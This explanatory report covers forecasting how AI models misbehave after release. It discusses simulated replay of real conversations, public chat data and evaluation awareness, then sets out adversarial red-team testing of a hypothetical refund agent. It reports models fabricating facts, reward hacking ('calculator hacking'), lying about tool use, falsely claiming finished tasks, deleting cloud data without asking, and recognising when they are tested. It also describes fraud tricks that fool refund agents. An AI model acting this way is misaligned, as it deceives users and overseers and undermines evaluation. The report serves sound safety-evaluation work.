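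Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easier to get here because some behaviours are always much more common than others. In every version, ChatGPT fabricates facts far more often than it praises extremists. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and actual rates is 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change gives a correlation of 0.87 and a median error that is also about 1.5.

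Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test against this assumption. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded after release, and K is the number flagged. The loss is high when the observed count was unlikely under the forecast. The simulation had a lower loss than the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test found no evidence of an overall advantage (p-value = 0.66).

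This score gives extra weight to common behaviours. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it added more to the loss than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation's average would have been slightly worse than that of the old rates.

Williams and colleagues defend the simulation by pointing out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Sorting the behaviours by how much they changed helps to produce this pattern, because the old rate is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. The simulation is more useful for warning that rates will change than for replacing the old rates.

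### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users make different requests, which changes the mix of cases in the transport formula. It can also go wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, which changes the failure rate on each case.

To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own users' conversations after its release. The model and the conversations now matched real use, so any systematic difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing this run with the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 had replied to GPT-5.2's users.

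The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. Errors from the environment and from other sources can also partly cancel out.

Using older conversations may affect forecasts more for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen after a big change in a model's capabilities. A new shopping tool, for instance, would bring requests that no past conversation contains. Rates also changed from week to week under the same model, typically by more than they did between models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of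 that. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Could the model tell?

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in real use, in simulation and in traditional tests:

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of GPT-5.2 says the conversation is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
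| The model's reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The simulation was far closer to real use than any of the traditional tests. When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with a school assignment. The model detected traditional tests almost perfectly, but this may not have required much insight, since it mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A simulated conversation contains such cues only if a real user put them there.

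This similarity may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of coding work inside the company. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several models did the original work, so differences between models could explain part of the gap. But Astra may have noticed flaws in the simulation that GPT-5.2 never faced in ordinary chats.

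### Replaying work that changes things

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, call online services and depend on systems that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, as the tests of July 2026 did. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. This model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past responses, as well as read-only access to some live services.

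Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 42%, so the judge could sometimes tell the difference.

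The best evidence that this works for agents comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it found increases "of similar magnitude". For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation predicted a decrease, with 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that neither result directly measures safety outside the company, where people use the models for different work.

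Some published forecasts have not been scored against real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts for ChatGPT and called the method "still experimental". By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. In April, it had estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although its simulations of the two models showed no significant change in harassment. Most of that gap probably comes from changes in the measurement or the sample of conversations rather than from better behaviour by the model.

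### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour in those replies with the models' rates in real use.

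For misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 3.6. That rose to 4.0 when the grader couldn't read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. The main study reports a smaller average error of 2.44 for the public WildChat conversations, but that figure covers three models and includes disallowed content. On the same basis, forecasts from recent private conversations had an average error of 1.75.

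In the main study, tests using WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing. They also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the models in the original conversations couldn't have shown that behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, as for the rest. The exact ratio is doubtful. It can't use the same kind of average as the 3.6, because these six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours and would have pushed that average far higher. But larger errors for these behaviours are easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and few involved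 anything like a long task with tools.

### Who checks the forecaster?

OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the simulations, built the graders and reported the results, and it has an obvious interest in showing that it can predict how its products will behave. But Williams and colleagues registered their tests in advance and published the one that failed. They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. The simulation had estimated rates more accurately than the challenging prompts for 8 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, but after the corrections it did so for only 6.

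Outsiders still can't regrade the private conversations, and both the forecast and the "actual" rate count only what OpenAI's grader flags. If the grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. This problem could get worse with newer models, because the graders depend on a model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

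Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same bias. A judge from a different company would be a better check.

### What past users can't reveal

A random sample of last month's conversations predicts next month's ordinary use fairly well, provided people keep asking for similar things, but it predicts rare disasters poorly. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

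The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same limit. Williams and colleagues found that the search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and they found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real conversations. But calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was easy to catch because it was fairly common.

The simulation can't reproduce opponents who adapt to the new model. Some past conversations include people who were trying to make ChatGPT misbehave, but they were responding to the old model and can't react to the new one's replies. Even an exact forecast of how often the new model gives in to such messages would therefore understate the danger from someone who keeps rewording them.

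## How can a test be designed to anticipate hostile conditions?

To learn how a new system will cope with opponents who adapt to it, an organisation has to recruit people to act as those opponents, decide what they may do, and use the results to make a forecast that real use could prove wrong. For example, an online shop might want an AI agent to issue refunds. People do cheat shops, and every failure costs the shop money. The shop's figures in this section are illustrative.

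### What could go wrong, and who would gain?

The shop starts by writing down a claim about deployment that is specific enough to test, unlike "the agent is ready." For example, it might claim that in a four-week trial with about 2,000 requests for refunds of up to $100, the agent will pay fewer than 30 refunds that the shop's policy forbids and will settle at least 80% of valid requests without help from staff. The 80% requirement matters because an agent that refused every request would never pay a wrong refund.

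Next, the shop lists the ways its test differs from the trial. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises testers to reach the system the way its users will, with the same tools, filters and memory. For example, if the agent remembers customers, a fraudster could spend a week winning its trust, and a test that starts every conversation afresh would miss this. Some differences will remain. Testers can't post real parcels, so the shop gives them ready-made records of returned goods, notes the difference and judges it harmless.

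The shop then asks who would gain if the agent failed. A customer might want $60 back for a jacket they have already worn. An organised group could use one trick on hundreds of accounts. An employee may know the agent's instructions and how large a refund can be before a person checks it. Some people would trick the agent for fun, like the journalists who talked a vending-machine agent into giving away a PlayStation. These people differ in skill, time and inside knowledge, so the shop needs testers who differ in the same ways.

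### How much effort does it take to cheat the agent?

The shop first has people play honest customers in 1,000 conversations, and it pays 10 wrong refunds (1%). It then runs scripts of 50 known tricks ten times each, including the claim that a parcel never arrived. Ten of these 500 attempts succeed (2%).

That 2% could mean that every trick works 2% of the time, or that one trick always works and the other 49 never do. A fraudster who tried each trick once would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and would always succeed in the second. The shop therefore has to look at the results for each trick. Suppose it finds that none worked more than twice.

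Finally, the shop hires 60 independent testers and gives each one up to eight hours to obtain a forbidden refund. Twenty are members of the public, 20 are professional fraud or security testers, and 20 are professionals who also get the agent's instructions. The table shows the share who have succeeded at least once:

| Time spent | Public | Professionals | Professionals with the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
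| 15 minutes | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 50% | 75% |

With only 20 people in each group, the true rate behind the observed 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even so, the scripts gave little indication that about half of professionals could cheat the agent within a working day.

A single success rate would leave out most of the information in this table. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the standard rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that takes the whole query budget. It proposes a score that discounts each success by the number of extra steps it took. This score is useful for comparing systems, but a low score could mean either that few attacks work or that many work slowly. The shop needs to know which, because slow attacks may not be worth a fraudster's time.

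*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead measures the time to the first success within a fixed budget, using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study time until death or relapse. This method is useful when testers quit early. Suppose 3 of the 20 professionals succeed in the first hour, two others then leave, and 4 of the remaining 15 succeed by the fourth hour. Counting the two who left as failures gives a success rate of 7 in 20, or 35%. Survival analysis gives 1 − (17/20 × 11/15), or 38%. But it assumes that those who left were as likely to succeed as those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because they were making no progress.

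Testers can run a short test and extrapolate the results to more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a success rate such as 90%. Its remaining errors tended to be underestimates of success after many attempts, so testers who extrapolate should expect the true success rate to be somewhat higher than predicted.

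The shop should also fix the time limits beforehand and report the results for all of them, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends for limits on the number of attempts. Otherwise it could publish only the 15-minute row. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a curve of results across such limits depends on the attacker and the judge as well as the model.

The time to a first success also doesn't show how quickly a tester can repeat it. Eight hours' work for a 50% chance of $100 is poorly paid, but a tester who can then repeat the method every ten minutes earns $600 an hour. The shop should therefore let successful testers continue for another hour and count the further refunds they get. If they get many, limiting refunds per customer may do more good than making the agent slightly harder to fool.

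### A forecast and a stopping rule

The shop expects 1,900 honest requests and 100 fraudulent ones in the trial. If fraudsters use known tricks, it expects to pay about 19 wrong refunds to honest customers and 2 to fraudsters, or 21 in total. If someone finds a trick that reliably gets a refund and half the fraudulent requests use it, the total rises to about 70. The shop writes down both forecasts before the trial and doesn't change them afterwards, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for ChatGPT.

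It then releases the agent to 5% of customers, chosen by account. If it chose requests at random instead, a fraudster could keep asking until the agent answered. Staff audit every refund within three days. The trial pauses if the agent pays 30 wrong refunds or sends even one refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase. The second condition follows Singapore AISI's advice to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall.

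If wrong refunds occur independently at the rate in the first forecast, the trial has about a 4% chance of reaching 30 wrong refunds. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is about 98%. The count never falls, so the shop can check it every day without raising the risk of a false alarm.

Losses could still exceed 30 refunds despite the pause. The agent handles about 71 requests a day, so it could approve more than 200 further refunds while the audits catch up. At $100 each, those would total over $20,000 in the worst case, compared with $3,000 for the first 30. Faster audits would reduce the possible loss more than a stricter limit would.

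Suppose the trial reaches 30 wrong refunds after 1,400 requests. Honest customers received 14 of them, close to the 13 expected by that point. Fraudsters received 16, when the shop expected one or two. They made 80 attempts, not many more than the 70 expected, but 20% succeeded instead of 2%. The shop's main forecasting error was therefore underestimating the success rate of fraud by a factor of ten.

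According to the audit, 13 of the 16 fraudsters sent back an empty box, and the agent paid as soon as the courier scanned the label. None of the testers had tried this, because the shop had given them ready-made return records instead of having them post parcels. The shop had judged this difference harmless. It now makes the agent wait to pay until the warehouse has opened the parcel, lets testers post real boxes, and adds a rule to pause whenever the same method works three times. The shop then needs a new test and a new forecast, because the old ones apply to an agent it no longer uses.

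If the trial had gone well, the shop could have moved to 25% of customers, and later to all of them. But a trial without problems is better evidence about honest customers than about fraudsters. An organised group has little reason to study an agent that handles 5% of a shop's refunds, and much more reason once it handles all of them. The shop should keep the $100 limit when it expands and raise it separately, so that the reward for fraud doesn't jump.

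### Choices that can change the result

If the team that built the agent also picks the testers, it may choose people who think the way it does. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses complaints that developers' own red teams aren't blinded enough, lack diversity, and use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users'. An outside organisation should recruit the testers, and its contract should let it publish their findings.

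The shop could pay everyone a flat fee, so that the curve includes people who fail, and add a bonus for each distinct method. In a challenge with the UK's AISI, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-team competitions, ranked testers by number of unique successes, then by speed. The top five all had 924 successes, so only speed separated them. Rewarding speed encourages testers to show how quickly an attack can work, but may steer them away from slow attacks that would do more damage.

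Staff who review suspicious refunds could prepare for a test if they knew the date, so the shop can tell them only that tests will happen at some point during the year. It can give the dates only to a manager who can step in before anyone calls the police.

Those reviewers also affect the score. Suppose the agent approved 25 wrong refunds for the people playing honest customers, and staff stopped 15 before any money left. The shop then wrongly paid 1% of these requests, although the agent wrongly approved 2.5%. In the trial, the same team might stop 30 of about 50 wrong approvals. At full scale, with 40,000 requests every four weeks, the agent would wrongly approve about 1,000. If the team could still stop only 30, the shop would wrongly pay about 2.4% of requests. The shop should report both rates and the staff hours spent achieving the lower one.

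The shop can publish its claim and scoring rules, but the developers shouldn't see the test cases, or they may fix those cases and little else. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautions against assuming early scores predict performance in all real-world uses. Hiding the test cases prevents cheating but doesn't make them realistic. Human testers are another source of prompts that developers can't prepare for. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that nobody can easily anticipate what thousands of different testers will type.

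The people running the shop can't keep successful attacks secret from the developers for long, because leaving a known vulnerability open in a working shop would be irresponsible. They can tell the developers about the method and withhold some variations for the next test.

Finally, the shop has to check that every case works. A person using only the agent's tools should be able to complete each valid request, and each attack should be possible. If the test accounts can't receive money, for instance, the agent will get credit for stopping attacks that could never have succeeded. CAISI staff spent several days improving the public hijacking test they used, partly by fixing faulty scenarios. Requests that nobody can satisfy still belong in the test, but the shop should label them and score whether the agent admits it can't help.

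The shop can also check how good the testers are by giving them a copy of the agent with a known flaw. If 2 in 20 find it, each tester has about a 10% chance of finding a flaw that well hidden, and there is about an 88% chance that at least one of 20 testers working independently will find it. If nobody finds the known flaw, a clean result on the real agent isn't very reassuring.

### What ARIA and FRAME have measured

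NIST's ARIA programme has already tried combining several kinds of test. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The three tasks were to discuss TV series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, and plan trips. Spoilers were a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information.

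Each application went through three levels of testing. Model testing used a short fixed list of prompts. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules. Field testers used it as they might at home, but they followed instructions such as "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel", so the field testing was still staged.

The non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited the red team and accepted any adult living in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, present results for three applications, based on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 sessions that experts annotated. NIST (2025) gives these risk scores, where 10 is the worst:

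| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall: red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall: field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Rule-breaking: model testing | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Rule-breaking: red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Rule-breaking: field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Fixed prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than it did when people used it, and made the other two look safer. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, that the meal planner may handle automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. Missed faults can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators' scores alone fall from 6.30 in model testing to 3.56 in field testing. The 6.30 is also based on a list of only eight prompts.

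The overall scores obscure the effect of hostile users because they include faults such as unnatural dialogue and unnecessary information. The TV guide, for example, scored worse overall with field testers than with red teamers. All three applications did worse with red teamers when scored only on rule-breaking. A test meant to anticipate attacks should report rule-breaking separately.

NIST also asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how much effort success took, on a scale of one to five. The answers could support a rough effort curve, but the scores didn't include the effort ratings. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models, since the scores don't yet account for uncertainty and each application had a different task. The scores also don't show which testing level best predicts behaviour after release. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme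 isn't designed for operational, oversight or certification testing. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

A follow-up to the pilot shows why publication rights matter. In October 2024, some of the pilot's 30 highest scorers attacked products from four companies at a security conference. They found 139 new ways to break AI systems, but the results were reportedly withheld for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

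Reva Schwartz, who helped design the ARIA pilot, now directs the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, March 2026) sets out FRAME's plan. Large panels of people would work through realistic tasks with an AI system while scripted chatbot sessions ran the same tasks. The researchers would log when people ignored the system, overrode it or gave up, and would score both sets of sessions the same way. This would directly measure the gap between scripted and human users, as the τ-bench comparison did, but across many kinds of work.

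FRAME has published no measurements so far. The March paper describes a design, and Virginia State University's *FRAME* page lists only aims, governance and ways to take part. The design also focuses more on the variety of ordinary users than on people trying to defeat the system. Testing the refund agent this way would improve the 1% estimate for honest customers and might reveal some misuse, but the shop would still need its paid testers.

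FRAME's funding rules are a useful model. Sponsors can pay for a study and choose its questions, but they don't control its methods, analysis or publication.

### Cost, bystanders, comparability and age

Hiring 60 testers for eight hours at $50 an hour would make the refund test cost $24,000 before bonuses. In Gray Swan's challenge, the top ten testers won a total of about $54,000. A large shop can easily justify this expense, since one undiscovered trick used 1,000 times at $60 each would cost it $60,000. A small shop that can't justify it can limit what the untested agent may do, rather than give it full powers, by capping refunds at $20 or having a person approve each one. Schwartz and Waters also propose sharing panels among many organisations, so that each doesn't have to recruit its own.

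The objection that tests can harm bystanders became harder to dismiss after the incidents of July 2026. The shop can mostly meet it by using its own money, test accounts and staff who have agreed to take part, and by applying the tighter controls on internet access that AISI adopted. The trial also involves real customers, so the shop should tell them they are dealing with an AI agent and let them ask for a person. These precautions work less well when the danger is to strangers. If testers want to know whether an agent will deceive someone who is unaware of the test, they can't get that person's consent first, and a volunteer who knows about the test may behave differently.

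Comparability is a harder problem, because different testers produce different curves for the same agent. Even a single contest can produce very different success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and just over 3% succeeded. The organisers then used the data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

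A company can compare an old agent with a new one by having each tester attack both, with half starting on the old agent and half on the new, so that differences in skill and practice largely cancel out. There is no similarly good way to compare results between companies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on the scope, structure or scoring of red-team exercises. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) offers a checklist for making the objectives of these exercises concrete, measurable and realistic, which would make the tasks more alike but not the testers. Singapore AISI still lists comparability across deployments as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a buyer shouldn't choose between two products because one company's testers needed four hours and another's needed eight.

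The last objection is that the results go out of date. Attackers will have better tools next year, and AI defenders will improve too. The shop can give each result an expiry date and retest sooner if the agent, its tools or the pattern of fraud changes. Rerunning the old scripts shows whether the agent has become worse at stopping known tricks, and bringing in new testers shows what current attackers can do. But nobody has established how long such a result stays accurate, so the expiry date is a guess. If the date is too late, the shop will learn this from monitoring only after it has lost some money.
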